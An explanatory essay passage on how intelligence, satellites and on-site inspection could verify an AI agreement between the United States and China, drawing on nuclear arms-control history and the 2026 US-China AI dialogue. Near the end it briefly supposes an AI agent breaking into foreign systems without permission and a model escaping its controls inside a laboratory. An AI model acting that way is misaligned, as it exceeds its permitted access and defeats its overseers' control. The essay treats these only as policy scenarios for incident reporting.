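Intelligence could therefore rule out a large violation but not a small one. Earlier inspections probably helped American analysts do even that, since the analysts were working from what they had already learned. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about their forces. A government that had never inspected a rival's AI projects would start with much less information.

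The treaty and its ban on interfering with satellites expired on 5 February 2026. When President Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in November, they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

If New START is a guide, outsiders can best police a limit on AI when a small violation would not matter much. A satellite could help enforce a ban on data centres above a certain size if a dangerous project needed one several times larger. It would be of little use against a laboratory that exceeded a limit on training compute by 5 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja make a related point in reply to David Abecassis, a critic who thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. If he is right, they say, transparency could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety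 margins.

### From a tip to a visit

Inspectors can also use intelligence to decide where to look. In 1992 North Korea admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellites had also photographed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, one of which North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993 the agency showed the photographs to its governing board and demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

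The tip did not get the inspectors into the two sites, because North Korea refused to admit them. But the country had agreed to inspections, so the agency could report the refusal to the Security Council as a violation.

A tip also helped inspectors find evidence of secret enrichment work in Iran. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which American intelligence probably knew about already. Inspectors who visited in February 2003 found a small enrichment plant nearly ready to operate and a much larger one under construction. Iran said it had not enriched any uranium. But later that year the inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively renovated the workshop before letting them take samples. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop.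 A satellite could not have found those particles, and the inspectors might not have gone to either place without the tip.

Intelligence can improve inspectors' chances of finding a violation. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres and is breaking the rules at one of them. Inspectors who visit ten at random have a 10 per cent chance of picking that one. If intelligence narrows the search to 20, ten visits give them a 50 per cent chance.

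Inspection helps intelligence in return, by checking its alarms. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of alarms about a bid for superintelligence were true. Suppose inspectors visit after each alarm, and correctly identify 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. If they confirm the alarm, the chance that it is true rises to

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 79 per cent.

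If they reject it, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, so even a hurried visit could prevent many mistaken attacks.

### Spies among the inspectors

The same cooperation can ruin an inspection if intelligence agencies use it to collect information for themselves. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that looked for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s, listened to Iraqi communications with help from American intelligence to find out where officials were moving hidden material. In January 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had also been using the commission to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. The Washington Post reported in March that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the commission's monitoring system without telling the commission, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military messages.

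Iraq had long said that the inspectors were spies, and it now had a good argument for keeping them out. They had left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. The Security Council created a new commission whose staff worked for the UN and not for their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to give them information in exchange. When inspectors returned, they judged Iraq's weapons more accurately than the agencies did.

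Intelligence services would be even more tempted to use inspectors of AI development. A device that measures traffic between chips sits inside the network that a spy would most like to enter. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, an inspector's notes on the cooling plant could also help saboteurs. Blix's rule would reduce the danger, and engineers from both governments could take identical devices apart before anyone installed one. The AI-assisted inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would let less information leave the building, but each side would still have to trust the software.

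### The proposed path

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards inspection, but they give no timetable. Their proposals and the arms-control record suggest roughly the following order.

| Step | What Washington would gain | What Beijing would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep spying | Some view of a closed industry | Early warning of American advances |
| Neither hides large sites nor interferes with satellites | Better counts of Chinese data centres | Fewer American false alarms |
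| Each reports incidents and its largest training runs | Facts that China normally keeps secret | News of American models before their release |
| Each can check where the other's chips are | Evidence about smuggling | A stronger case for buying chips legally |
| Inspectors visit declared sites | Knowledge of what Chinese chips are doing | The same knowledge about the laboratories in the lead |
| Both agree how to answer a violation | Less risk of a secret Chinese project | A limit on the American lead |

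The second step is the easiest, but it favours the United States because China has much more left to reveal. American data centres already appear in permits and investor calls. China would probably want something in return, perhaps early notice of large American training runs.

The main objection is that states would respond to a threat of sabotage by hiding and fortifying their projects, long before they reached the later steps. Inspectors would then have fewer known places to visit, and any government proposing a visit would look as if it were choosing targets. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can put pressure on reluctant states, and it sometimes has. Iran accepted wider inspections in late 2003, when American troops were in neighboring Iraq and Iran risked referral to the Security Council. But North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under pressure, and Iran suspended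 cooperation with inspectors after the 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites. The United States and China are also far harder to coerce than either country.

A site can be hardened against attack and still be inspected. The Cold War powers put missiles in silos built to survive nearby nuclear explosions, and satellites could still count them. Air defences and thick concrete also protect a data centre without concealing it. Concealment is the greater problem. Mazarr, who rejects sabotage, recommends "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of the American AI industry, but he also wants the best possible knowledge of Chinese programmes. If both governments followed this advice, each would hide what the other most wanted to see. His plan would fit better with inspection if it protected the industry without hiding it.

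Time may be the harder obstacle. An American satellite first photographed the Soviet Union in 1960. The two governments did not protect such satellites by treaty until 1972, and did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. AI developers double the capacity of their largest site every seven months, so governments that waited for trust to grow at that pace would probably be too late.

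### Which questions need consent

Any AI agreement would rely partly on satellites to verify compliance. They could check a ban on new giant data centres fairly well, and a rule against concealment would help. They could do very little to check compliance with a rule on how laboratories use their chips.

| Question | From satellites | With agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large data centre here? | Usually clear | Inspectors can confirm it |
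| How much power can it use? | A good estimate | A meter reading |
| Which chips does it contain? | A guess | Serial numbers and a count |
| Are the chips busy? | Perhaps, from heat | Operating records |
| Are they training a model or serving customers? | No | Traffic records and repeated computations |
| Has an intelligence recursion begun? | No | Research records and interviews, though definitions may differ |
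| Is there a small secret cluster? | No | Only if a tip leads inspectors to it |
| Has a laboratory deleted a model? | No | Inspectors can watch one copy being erased, but others may exist |

Even inspectors would struggle with the last two questions, so a government would have to keep using spies and informants whatever it had agreed.

### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 China and the United States held their first AI dialogue as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. After the presidents met later that month, the two governments promised another exchange by November, along with the incident channel.

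It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese site reports that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as upcoming. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result.

The governments have said little about the contents of the dialogue. Bessent expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he gave no details. Neither side's public statements mention monitoring or inspection. Comparing test methods would be useful, but it would not let either government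 test the other's models.

A Chinese commentary comes closer to a rule that could be checked. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces a post from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The post proposes that China and the United States agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. These are a commentator's suggestions, though the account says it spoke to people involved in the Chinese negotiations.

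In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to their own governments before the two can agree when to notify each other. He suggests that an AI agent entering foreign systems without permission would be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. He also told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

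A channel for reporting AI incidents could still give intelligence agencies claims to check. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, American investigators could compare China's report with the hospital's records. They would have no such records if a model escaped its controls inside a Chinese laboratory but never reached a foreign computer. If China didn't report the escape, the United States would have to learn of it from spies, and might have to expose them in order to complain.
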